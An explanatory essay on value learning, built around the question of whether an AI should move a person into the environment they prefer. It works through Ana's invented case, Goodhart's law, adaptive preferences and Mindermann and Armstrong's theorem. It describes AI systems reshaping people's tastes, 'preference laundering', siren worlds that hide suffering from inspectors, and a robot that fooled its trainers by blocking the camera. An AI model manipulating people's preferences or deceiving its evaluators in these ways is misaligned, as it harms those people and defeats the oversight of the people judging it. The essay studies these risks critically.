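# Should an AI that controls a person's surroundings move them into the environment they prefer?

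## The proposal to put people in the environment they prefer

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI that infers what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback, and then acts on the result. What people want depends partly on their environment, which includes where they live, the company they keep and the information that reaches them. Someone who moves from a city to a fishing village will probably come to want different food, different ways to spend an evening and perhaps a different sort of friend. So an AI that can learn a person's wants and rearrange their surroundings could move them into the environment it thinks they would like best, and the move may change what they like.

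A reader proposed roughly this in 2021, in a comment on a blog post. Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts on a forum for research into AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), had attacked a common assumption about value learning, that each person has one true preference function, a scoring of all possible worlds, which the AI either matches or fails to match. The introductory post denies that humans have any such function. A person's values can't be observed directly, and inferring them requires a theory. That theory involves choices, such as what counts as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. The original version of the post also said that the inferred preferences depend on the state of the environment.

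The reader, who commented anonymously, saw no problem with preferences that vary with the environment, provided the person has coherent preferences within each environment and coherent preferences about which environment to be in. The reader would want apples in the ancestral environment, Doritos in the modern one, and in some transhuman future a simulated wafer that triggers artificial bliss. An AI handing out food would only need to check which environment the person is in and choose accordingly. If the AI also controls the environment, the reader's answer was "No big deal, just put me in my preferred environment", which for this reader was the one with the wafers.

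The comment acknowledges a difficulty with its proposal, which is that the preferred environment might depend on the present one. The modern reader wants to migrate to the transhuman world, while the ancestral reader finds the AI frightening and wants it to go away. The comment treats this as one more inconsistency, no worse than that of a person who wants an orange when holding an apple and an apple when holding an orange. It argues that any being with varying preferences would need a way to settle such cases, so the environment adds no special problem. Steiner replied that people lack coherent preferences even within a single environment.

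The proposal relies on a distinction between two kinds of preference. A preference within an environment is what a person chooses or wants while living there, such as Doritos in the modern world. A preference over environments is about which one the person would rather live in. An AI that picks the right snack leaves the person's tastes as they are, but an AI that picks the environment also picks, intentionally or not, which tastes the person will have from then on. Most of the disagreement about the proposal concerns the move from the first kind of preference to the second.

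### What the AI would have to learn

Some people want machines to learn values because the instructions programmers write tend to come out wrong. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Nate Soares on value learning, says that a superintelligent machine will do what its makers programmed it to do, which could be a poor match for what they intended. A system that learned what to value might avoid this mismatch.

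Most methods for learning what a person prefers start from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers the reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would best explain a person's choices. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate, so the AI has to predict the rest from a small sample. He calls this the value generalization problem. He proposes that human values have a rational structure, so an AI could infer some of them from others.

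An AI has even less behaviour from which to infer a person's preferences over environments. It can watch them choose between thousands of meals, but it will see them choose between whole ways of living only a handful of times, if that. It will never see how they would feel after a year in a place they have not been to, and it has no behaviour to go on for the transhuman wafers.

An AI that acts on estimates of this kind is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a measure tends to break its link with what people wanted it to measure. Steiner gives the example of a hundred-question test whose scores correlate with how much pupils know. If the authorities change the schools in whatever way raises the scores, pupils will learn the hundred answers and little else. The link can break in several ways. Suppose an AI estimates, with some error, how much a person would like each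 of a thousand places. The top place probably ranks first partly because the AI overestimated how much the person would like it. It is also likely to be an extreme place, unlike those where the AI learned what the person enjoys, and a pattern that held in ordinary towns may fail there. Or the AI may find a way to raise the measure, such as the person's answers to a questionnaire, without benefiting the person.

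All of this assumes that there is a right answer, which the estimate could get wrong. Steiner thought the usual statement of Goodhart's law was misleading because it compares the AI's target with a set of true values, which he did not believe exist. The reader granted that the standard remedies for the law would need some modification when preferences vary with the environment, but expected the modifications to be feasible.

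### What AI systems can already change

The AI systems of 2026 control some of a person's surroundings, though much less than the AI in the proposal would. Recommendation feeds select much of what people read, watch and hear. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over a weekend, and users who come to depend on AI therapists and AI romantic partners as their main source of support. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* describes a home assistant, available in 19 countries, that can start a household routine when a camera detects an event the resident has described in ordinary words. In September, *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) reported a later update that lets people combine a media command with a command to the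 lights or other devices in a single request. Recommendation feeds are closer to the proposal than the home assistant is, because they select what to show a person, while the assistant mostly carries out requests.

### Ana

An invented case helps compare the different views of the proposal. Ana lives in Town, and an AI can leave her there or move her to a place called the Retreat. The case covers 12 months. With her current tastes, Ana rates a month in Town at 6 and a month in the Retreat at 2. One month in the Retreat would change her tastes, and from then on she would rate a month in Town at 3 and a month in the Retreat at 9.

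| | A month in Town | A month in the Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Ana with her town tastes | 6 | 2 |
| Ana after one month in the Retreat | 3 | 9 |

If Ana stays in Town, her tastes stay the same. If she moves, she keeps her old tastes for the first month, and they change at the end of it. Her wants are coherent within each environment, so she meets the reader's first condition, but she fails the second because her preference between environments depends on where she has been living. Unlike the person with the apple and the orange, who always wants whatever they do not have, Ana wants to stay wherever she has been living.

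Comparing the 9 with the 6 in the table makes sense only if Ana used the same scale before and after her tastes changed. She may have, but her later 9 might be no easier to compare with her earlier 6 than one person's 9 is with a stranger's 6. Any rule that adds the figures together also depends on the scale being the same.

Suppose the Retreat is a recovery clinic. Ana drinks heavily, her friends meet in the bar under her flat, and she is close to losing her job. A month of early nights, shared meals and no alcohol sounds dreadful to her, which is why she gives the Retreat a 2. After a month there, she sleeps through the night, has made friends among the other patients, and thinks of her old evenings almost with dread. She now gives Town a 3 and the clinic a 9. Many people would say that the AI had helped Ana, and some would say so even if she had protested the whole way there.

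Suppose instead that the Retreat is a comfortable room with a screen, showing an entertainment feed that adjusts to Ana from second to second. In this version she does not drink. She sings in a choir, likes her job well enough, and thinks a month in front of a screen would be wasted, so she gives the Retreat a 2. By the end of the month, she can no longer sit through a rehearsal or a dinner, and she sincerely gives Town a 3 and the feed a 9. Most people would say that the AI had harmed her and that her 9 was part of the damage.

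The table is the same in both stories. Its ratings are Ana's own, so they already include her health to whatever extent she cares about it. Someone who trusts the numbers could object that the stories are unfair, because drinking is bad for Ana's health and a proper set of ratings would account for that. But to add a separate figure for health, somebody has to decide that it counts beyond how much she cares about it, and nothing in her preferences supports that decision.

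*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a formal model of preferences that an AI can alter. In one example, the AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them and want to see more. It seems obvious that Bob's wishes as a believer should not settle whether the AI did right, but this can seem less obvious when the same mathematics describes a different situation, and in some situations the influence looks desirable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not determine how the AI should behave. The argument appeals to intuition, as Ana's case does, so a reader who feels no difference between the clinic and the feed has no reason to accept it.

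### Paternalism and manipulation

People who feel the difference usually explain it with facts the table leaves out, such as whether Ana agreed to go and how the AI got her there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* says that one party acts paternalistically towards another when it meets three conditions: it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and does so only because it believes this will promote their welfare, interests or values. An AI that carries Ana off to the clinic because it predicts a run of 9s meets all three, as does an AI that sends her to the feed for the same reason. If the AI sends her to the feed because a company earns money from her viewing, it doesn't meet the third condition, so its act isn't paternalism and is harder to excuse.

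The second condition matters for the reader's proposal, because a preference is not the same thing as consent. A person who does not know what someone is doing to them has not consented to it, even if they would have liked the idea. An AI that correctly inferred that a man would prefer the seaside, and moved him there in his sleep, would have acted without his consent. (The reader, to be fair, was inviting the AI to go ahead.)

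People who think paternalism is sometimes justified disagree about how far it may go. Soft paternalists would interfere only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander who cannot warn him may hold him back, but must let him go if he turns out to know about the damage. On this view, an AI might keep Ana at the clinic long enough to learn whether her refusal was a real choice or an effect of the drinking. A separate distinction is between weak paternalists, who would correct only the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, and strong paternalists, who would also overrule ends they consider mistaken or irrational. A strong paternalist could keep Ana in the clinic on the grounds that she is wrong to want her old life back. The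 same view could justify pulling her out of the feed in the sixth month, even though she now gives it a 9.

As a working definition, manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers have not agreed on a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) says that writers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, and it sorts most accounts by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. That fits an AI that quietly filters Ana's news until Town looks hopeless, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly, because their victims almost always notice them. The AI would be persuading Ana if it told her everything it knew about the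 Retreat and left the decision to her. Letting her flat go cold until she asked to leave would be pressure, and she might know exactly what the AI was doing.

The knowledge a system needs to learn a person's values can also help it manipulate the person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours fitting models to individuals, concedes that a system that knows someone's biases and emotional weak points in detail could tailor its persuasion to that person. It could also gradually shift their preferences to serve someone else's ends, which the paper calls "preference laundering".

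An AI that reshapes Ana's tastes on purpose needs a justification, even though anywhere she lives will shape them, as town has for years. One defence of such an AI is that some influence is unavoidable, so the AI cannot be at fault merely for influencing her. Kanwal and Tran also find it implausible that AI systems could avoid influencing preferences at all, but they conclude that people should govern the influence. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, argue similarly that every choice has to be presented in some way, so presenting it deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He bumps a rival for the job out through the closing doors, and the fact that he had to bump into someone does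 not excuse this.

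## The view that preferences about environments are enough

The reader's comment amounts to a rule with two levels. The lower level has a ranking for each environment, which orders the things a person could have while living there. The upper level ranks the environments themselves, as the person would order them from wherever they live now. An AI that can't change where the person lives gives them whatever comes first in the ranking for that place. An AI that can change it moves the person to the environment they now rank first, then uses that environment's ranking to choose what to give them.

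The upper level may contain many rankings, one for each place the person might be judging from. When they all agree, the rule gives a single answer. Suppose Ana, with her town tastes, had rated a month in the Retreat 7 instead of 2. She would then want to leave Town, which she rates 6. Once settled in the Retreat, she would rate it 9 and Town 3, so she would want to stay. Her tastes would have changed as much as in the original case, but she would never object. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong for an AI to change a person's tastes has to explain why this move would be wrong.

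The rankings only have to agree on which place is best. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. When one policy is best according to all of them, they think it is the natural one to choose. So Ana could change her mind about every place below the top one, and the rule would still apply.

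The rule also avoids two of the difficulties in Ana's case. It uses only her ranking of places at one time, so it never compares her later 9 with her earlier 6. And nobody has to decide how much her health matters beyond how much she cares about it. But the rule assumes that people have such rankings, which Steiner doubted.

### Is it an ordinary inconsistency?

On Ana's original numbers the rankings disagree, so an AI that goes by her present one will keep her wherever it finds her.

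The reader thought this was an ordinary inconsistency, which any being whose preferences vary needs a technique to handle. The reader has a point. People buy different food when they shop hungry than when they shop after lunch. Nobody concludes from this that they have no preferences, and they handle the inconsistency by writing a list beforehand.

One such technique is to go by the person's present ranking, and it gives mixed results. It keeps the Ana who sings in a choir away from the feed, but it leaves the Ana who drinks living above the bar. It also takes Ana's starting point as given, even if someone else chose it for her. If a company put her in front of the feed last month, an AI that takes over today will leave her there.

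One could instead ask Ana which version of herself should decide. Her answer would be a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. Other economists had tried this approach. The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) objects, in the draft *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, that it again assumes fixed preferences, this time at the level of meta-preferences. Ana's meta-preferences may also change. After a month of the feed, she may well think that the Ana who knows the feed should decide.

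The comparison with apples and oranges seems weakest here. A person can compare the two fruits, and picking one up does not change how they think. Ana has to think in either Town or the Retreat, and the AI controls which. Each technique so far either uses the preferences of one of the two Anas or has one of them choose.

### Going round in circles

In Ana's case, the AI at least stops moving her eventually, but if there are three environments, an AI following the rule may never stop. Suppose she rates a month in each of three places as follows.

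| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tastes formed in A | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| With tastes formed in B | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| With tastes formed in C | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Every row is a consistent ranking. But she prefers B when she is in A, C when she is in B, and A when she is in C, so the AI keeps moving her from one to the next forever.

How bad this is depends on how fast her tastes change. If they lag a month behind her, as in the original case, and the AI moves her every month, she spends each month in a place she rates at 7. She may just like to travel. If her tastes change on the day she arrives, she rates every month at 5, the same as if she had stayed in A, and she has also paid for each move. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, describes a person who feels that things keep improving but ends up back where they started.

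An AI that always moves a person into the environment they prefer would move them back and forth between two environments if they stopped preferring each one on reaching it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life if he took it up. This AI would push him into poetry and then, presumably, help him out again.

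### Preferences that favour the status quo

Von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive when people value their present situation more highly than they would in a different one. His formal definition is that a person who is used to x but prefers y will still prefer y to x once they are used to y. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Ana's preferences between Town and the Retreat are adaptive. The person who always wants the other fruit has what he calls anti-adaptive preferences.

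He then defines an improving sequence as a series of situations in which the tastes a person forms in each one lead them to prefer the next. He proves that, under certain assumptions, no improving sequence returns to its starting point when preferences are adaptive.

The assumptions are essential because favouring the status quo does not by itself prevent cycles. Ana's preferences among A, B and C are adaptive, because after moving from A to B she still prefers B to A, and the same holds for the other two moves, yet she keeps cycling through the three environments. Von Weizsäcker uses the rankings in the table to make this point.

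His theorem concerns baskets of goods, and in its basic version the previous period's basket always determines a person's tastes. It assumes continuity, meaning that a small enough change in the baskets or in the person's tastes does not reverse a strict preference. It also assumes non-satiation, meaning that a basket with more of every good is better, whatever the person's tastes. The third assumption, regularity, concerns indifference curves, which join baskets that a person likes equally. With two goods, if curves for two different sets of tastes pass through the same basket, they must either coincide or meet only there. With more than two goods, he also assumes that if a person can improve their situation by going from x to y and then to z, they can do so by going through some mixture of x and z instead of y.

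These assumptions suit groceries better than places to live. There may be no mixture of a fishing village and a city, and it is hard to say what more of everything would mean for a town. A defender of the rule could reply that an environment is also a bundle of things, such as quiet, company and daylight, and that a powerful AI could adjust each by degrees. The theorem might then apply to some environments, but it would not cover a choice among three places that the AI can't blend.

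Von Weizsäcker also gives a much shorter proof, which works for separate places but needs a common scale. Write u(B|A) for how much Ana likes B with tastes formed in A, and assume she likes every place at least as much once she is used to it as she would with any other tastes. Then, if she moves from A to B to C and prefers each move when she makes it:

u(A|A) < u(B|A) ≤ u(B|B) < u(C|B) ≤ u(C|C)

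If places don't lose their appeal when people settle into them, her liking for the place she is used to rises with every move, so she can never get back to A. In the table, her rating of B falls from 7 to 5 once she is used to it, which breaks this assumption and makes the circle possible. A defender can therefore rule out circles by adopting the assumption, but only by comparing earlier and later ratings, which the rule itself didn't require.

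### Who orders the steps

Von Weizsäcker's second theorem gives the defender a stronger result than the absence of circles. Again assuming continuity and non-satiation, it shows that a fixed ranking lies behind a person's changing preferences if no improving sequence returns to its start and if what the person ends up choosing on a given budget does not depend on their initial tastes. He calls this ranking a quasi-utility function, V. One situation has a higher V than another exactly when an improving sequence leads from the second to the first.

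He introduces the idea with a case like Ana's, in which a person used to A prefers A and a person used to B prefers B. He doesn't think economists should then say "stay put, wherever you are", because a person who would refuse to jump from A to B might be glad to go there by small steps, with their tastes changing on the way. If no such steps lead back to A, B is in a sense better.

This could help the Ana who drinks. She would refuse a month in the clinic, but she might welcome a quieter flat, then dinner with a neighbour who doesn't drink, then a few evenings at the clinic, and by then a month there might appeal to her. If she would never welcome the steps in the other direction, V ranks the clinic above Town. This ranking uses only the preferences she had at each step, and nobody had to move her against her will.

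The same method can take the other Ana to the feed. She would refuse a month of it, but she might enjoy half an hour after rehearsal. Once she is used to that, she prefers an hour, and later she would rather skip rehearsal. She welcomes each step, so V ranks the feed above Town. Because there are no circles, no series of steps that she would welcome leads back to Town.

Whoever draws up the options therefore has a great deal of control over where she ends up. She stays in Town if the AI offers only Town or a month of the feed, but she ends up in front of the feed full time if the AI offers it in half-hour portions. The theorem guarantees that she won't come back to where she started, but that does little to help her here.

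One reply is that people want improvement even though they know it will change them. Von Weizsäcker takes it as an axiom that people prefer an improving sequence to staying as they are, provided they expect that it won't lead them back. He considers this a weak assumption, and for a rising income it probably is. But the Ana who sings might take half an hour tonight and still refuse the whole series if someone told her how it ended. Von Weizsäcker discusses a similar case in politics, where a majority likes a reform but votes it down because of what they expect to follow. He calls this "implicit paternalism" and thinks it goes against the spirit of a free society. Yet Ana doesn't seem wrong to turn down the half-hour for the same reason.

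He does worry about other people steering the process. If a person's starting tastes affect where they settle, they can get stuck in the worse of two stable situations. For example, the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own health care system, and he suspects that two of the three would gain by changing. A seller could also profit by pushing a customer's tastes towards the worse outcome. He suggests that advertising might be illegitimate when it keeps people in an inferior situation where they would not otherwise have settled, and he mentions cigarettes. But V determines which situation is inferior, and it ranks the feed above Town, where Ana would otherwise have stayed, so the feed passes his test.

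### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein addressed a related problem in 2008, when they proposed that a nudge should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein says this standard was meant to limit the mild paternalism he and Thaler accept, not to show that nudges aren't paternalistic. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which is better than the driver at finding the route but lets the driver choose the destination.

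The standard works well when people already want what the nudge helps them do. Sunstein invents a student, Joan, who drinks more than she would like. Her university tells students, accurately, that four in five of them drink no more than twice a month. Joan cuts back and is glad she did. If the Ana who drinks had often said she wished she could stop, helping her stop could meet the standard before she went to the clinic, even if she was not looking forward to it.

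Mary's case is harder. A default rule enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, which she prefers and has no wish to leave. In a parallel world, she starts in an expensive plan with broad cover and prefers that one. Sunstein accepts that she will think herself better off whichever plan she starts in, so the standard can't be used to choose between them.

*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) extends the problem to transformative experiences, an idea the philosopher L. A. Paul developed. Such experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Paul and Sunstein argue that people facing these decisions might be happy with whichever option they took, so the standard gives no unique answer. They think a direct appeal to welfare might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether the two resulting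 lives can be compared.

Unlike Mary, Ana has a clear preference beforehand, and a defender of the standard might go by that preference. But another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, enjoys talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. Afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Few people would say that his earlier preference should have determined whether to warn him.

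Sunstein replies that the standard still excludes a good deal. When an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, a woman named Gretchen starts eating them and likes them. If she had disliked them, the nudge would have failed the standard. This is a fair defence of nudges, because a cafeteria manager has little power over whether Gretchen likes salad. But an AI that controls what Ana sees and whom she meets for a year might be able to make her like many things, and anything she came to like would pass, so the standard excludes less as the AI's power to change her grows. Sunstein sees this danger and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

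### An addiction that is always satisfied

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a case in which it hardly matters who judges. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The injections give no pleasure. The desire becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour but is otherwise not unpleasant, and you will always have plenty of the drug.

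The case comes from the book's appendix, *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. There Parfit considers the Success Theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that it fulfils their preferences about it. These preferences must actually be fulfilled. If you want other people not to deceive you, it is bad for you when they do, even if you never find out. On this theory, an AI could not satisfy Ana's preferences by making her falsely believe she had what she wanted. The theory does not rule out the drug, though, because the addict's desire really is fulfilled every morning. If a good life is one with the greatest total of fulfilled desire, the drug makes your life better, yet Parfit expected almost everyone to turn it down.

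Parfit concluded that the theory should look at preferences about a life, or a large part of one, as a whole. You prefer a life without the addiction, and satisfying your daily desire for the drug doesn't outweigh that. The upper level of the reader's rule works in much the same way. An AI following it would check whether you now rank life with the drug above life without it, find that you don't, and not give you the drug. So Parfit's case counts against an AI that adds up satisfied desires, but not against the rule. An AI that adds up desires would also send Ana to the Retreat, since eleven months at 9 outweigh one at 2.

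The rule works less well for a drug that also makes people glad to be addicted, as the feed does to Ana. In the appendix's milder example of this kind of conflict, Parfit could go to a party or stay home and read *King Lear*, and he would regret neither choice. If a lack of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He therefore counts the preferences he would have had in both cases and gives more weight to the stronger preference.

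Ana in Town prefers Town by four points, and Ana in the Retreat prefers the Retreat by six. Parfit's suggestion therefore favors the Retreat, whether it is the clinic or the feed. A defender of the rule can reject the suggestion because comparing six points with four requires a common scale. But then the choice between the two Anas again depends on where she happens to be living.

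## The view that a person has no single preference to act on

Steiner replied to the reader that people don't even have the lower-level rankings for a single environment. If someone offers you Doritos or an apple and you say "apple", they revise their idea of what you like. This usually works, because people mostly act in ways that make sense given some set of preferences. But people also act irrationally, even in surroundings they know well, and then no single ranking fits everything they do. The reader builds a large set of preferences out of smaller, more local ones, and the smallest have to come straight from facts about the person. If those are incoherent, there is no lower level from which to build a coherent set.

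The Ana who drinks has this problem even if she never leaves Town. In the evening she stays at the bar until it closes, and in the morning she tells her sister she wants to stop drinking. Suppose an AI that goes by her evenings would rate Town 9 and the clinic 0, while an AI that goes by her mornings would rate Town 3 and the clinic 4. The averages are 6 and 2, the same as her original ratings. An AI that goes by her mornings would move her to the clinic, while one that goes by her evenings or by the average would keep her in Town. The clinic rates higher only if her mornings get more than nine-tenths of the weight, and the AI can't learn from anything she does what the weight should be.

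Steiner accepts that one response is to get better at inferring people's utility functions (numerical scores for how much they prefer each outcome), though somebody would have to define "better". He would rather learn to work with other kinds of descriptions of preferences.

The original version of his introductory post listed five things that an inference about preferences depends on:

- what state the environment is in
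- which physical system the preferences belong to, such as Ana alone or Ana together with the phone that reminds her about choir practice
- how to get from that system to preferences, for instance through its choices or its words
- how to resolve inconsistencies, such as the one between Ana's evenings and her mornings
- how to extend the preferences to new situations, such as a clinic she has never seen

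Steiner's claim is that there is no uniquely correct way to do these things and that different ways can give very different results.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result that supports part of this claim. They give the AI a large advantage by assuming it already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, which they call the person's policy, π. The AI must explain this policy using a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function scores what the person could do in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense, biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

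Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Ana's behaviour is therefore consistent with her loving the bar and planning well, but also with her wanting to be a nun and planning extremely badly.

Watching Ana in more environments would not help an AI that doesn't know how irrational she is. Even after seeing her live in both Town and the Retreat, it could not rule out any reward function. If the AI could assume that people always choose what is best for them, it could resolve much of the uncertainty about their rewards by observing them in enough different environments.

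The AI could fall far short of the best policy. This shortfall, as measured by a given reward function, is called regret. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Ana's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The table applies their argument to Ana, using five pairs that all predict the same behaviour.

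| What Ana wants | How she plans | What an AI serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Company, sleep and a job | Fairly well, but badly after three drinks | Help her drink less |
| Nothing, since everything scores 0 | She does what she does regardless | Anything |
| Whatever she does scores 1, everything else 0 | She picks the highest score | Keep her doing exactly what she does |
| Whatever she does scores −1, everything else 0 | She picks the lowest score | Stop her doing any of it |
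| The exact opposite of the first row | She plans in reverse | Keep her lonely, tired and out of work |

The three pairs in the middle are absurd but very simple. Running the planner on the reward function turns a program for any pair that fits Ana into a program for her behaviour. A few more lines then produce any of the three absurd pairs, so the shortest program for each is not much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

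The last row needs only two minus signs. Mindermann and Armstrong define the reverse of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). If the reversed planner receives the reversed reward function, the signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what Ana wants from its exact opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Even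 if Mindermann and Armstrong are wrong about this, simplicity won't single out the sensible pair, because the absurd ones are always close to the shortest.

### What the AI would have to assume

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption might be that what Ana says about her drinking when sober counts for more than what she orders at midnight. An AI with that assumption could discard most of the table. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from data.

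Armstrong later suggested that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes value learning hopeless. Steiner thought language models were good at stating how people want an AI to interpret them, but he did not see a good way to make a model use those statements when it interprets people.

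The assumptions also affect whether we conclude that the AI has wronged Ana. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that an AI may be manipulating people if it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function very badly. The Ana who sang in a choir now watches the feed all day. If she still has a singer's reward function and the feed has wrecked her planning, the AI has manipulated her by this definition. If her reward function has changed and she plans as well as ever, the AI has not manipulated her. Both explanations fit everything she does, so the AI's makers have to choose between them on other grounds.

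### Comparing one model with another

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of his sequence, Steiner argues that researchers should stop looking for a person's true values and work out how an AI could learn values without them. He calls the usual version of Goodhart's law, which assumes a fixed standard, Absolute Goodhart. His replacement, Relative Goodhart, compares one method of inferring a person's values with other reasonable methods, especially those that seem obvious when people talk about what they want. Optimisation can make these methods disagree even if none of them finds the person's true values.

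Suppose an AI has ten models of what you like to eat. For one strange meal, nine predict you would rate it 2 out of 10 and the tenth predicts 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that averages the predictions will serve you the meal. Steiner would rather give more weight to the pessimistic models, or lower the score of any option on which the models differ widely. He wants the AI to keep the world within the "domain of validity" of a person's preferences, his term for the range of situations in which reasonable models of those preferences roughly agree.

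As he points out, this caution depends on there being no true model. If exactly one of the ten were right, and each were equally likely to be, you would ordinarily take the average, and so you should eat the meal. Someone who believes in true preferences could still refuse the meal, but would need a different reason, such as doubting that any meal could deserve a 1,000.

Steiner also worries that AI systems will settle conflicts between preferences in ways people would reject. He likes both dancing and the taste of sugar, and it is obvious to him that he should not give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar all day. An AI that compared the two by adding up moments of pleasure might conclude that he should. He wants the AI to learn from people how they want to be interpreted and how they want such conflicts settled. Steiner accepts that this is circular, because the AI has to interpret people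 in some way before it can learn how they want to be interpreted. He says the interpretation it ends up with will depend partly on the one it starts with.

Steiner's view conflicts most directly with the reader's hopes for the transhuman wafers. He denies that an indescribably good world is hidden among the strange states where models of a person diverge, and thinks that in those states the idea of a person having preferences stops making sense. The reader would have the AI go to such a world because it would be the best environment by the reader's present ranking.

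### Choosing from a thousand environments

An AI that only picks snacks for Ana in Town chooses from a short list of things she has mostly tried. An AI that controls her environment can choose from a vast number of possible places, so its errors matter more, even if there is a right answer.

Suppose n environments are equally good for Ana. The AI estimates how good each one is and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. Since the environments are equally good, the AI picks the one with the largest error. On average, it overrates that environment by the expected value of the largest of n such errors.

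| Environments compared | Average overrating of the one chosen |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If Ana would actually rate all 1,000 places a 6, the AI's highest estimate will average 9.24. Its errors would probably be similar for similar places, which would reduce the overestimate.

A commenter on one of Steiner's posts objected that overestimating the top-ranked option need not lead to a worse choice. If the errors are equally large for every option, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the result will merely fall short of the AI's estimate. Steiner agreed, but replied that the errors are not equally large in practice. Models that fit the same data tend to agree on cases close to that data and can differ enormously on cases far from it.

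An AI can send a person to a worse place if its estimates are less accurate for some places than for others. Suppose the AI compares 990 ordinary towns, each really a 6 for Ana, with 10 very strange places, each really a 4. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the towns and 3 for the strange places. The highest estimate will average about 7.6 among the towns and about 8.6 among the strange places. If the AI picks the place with the highest estimate, it will send Ana to a strange place about 70% of the time, and she will lose two points each time.

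An AI could correct for this by lowering the estimates it was least sure of, which would keep it close to the environments it has data about. But it would need to know how large its errors were, and Mindermann and Armstrong's result means that it could be confident, predict Ana's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants.

### Places that are good at looking good

Armstrong has an argument against relying on Ana to inspect the places before the AI moves her. He imagines an evil superintelligence restricted to designing future worlds and showing them honestly to human inspectors, who decide which one to create. It would design what he calls a siren world, which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details the inspectors never reach. A whole world is far more complicated than any set of checks people could run on it, which leaves plenty of room to hide things.

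Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the scenario. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds even if no one designs them, so an AI that searches every possible world for the one that looks best to the inspectors could find one. It might be more likely to find a marketing world, where nothing terrible is hidden but everything is arranged to make a good impression. People who are really happy don't spend their days announcing it, so a ruler whose puppets can display any sign of happiness on command will probably score higher on whatever scale the inspectors use than a ruler whose people are happy and independent.

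Steiner mentions a similar result in a small-scale experiment, where people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball by judging its attempts. The robot fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. He also describes trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring, which leads the dolphins to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The trainers can solve this by inspecting the whole pool before giving a reward. Ana would need to inspect the whole Retreat, including what a month there would do to her.

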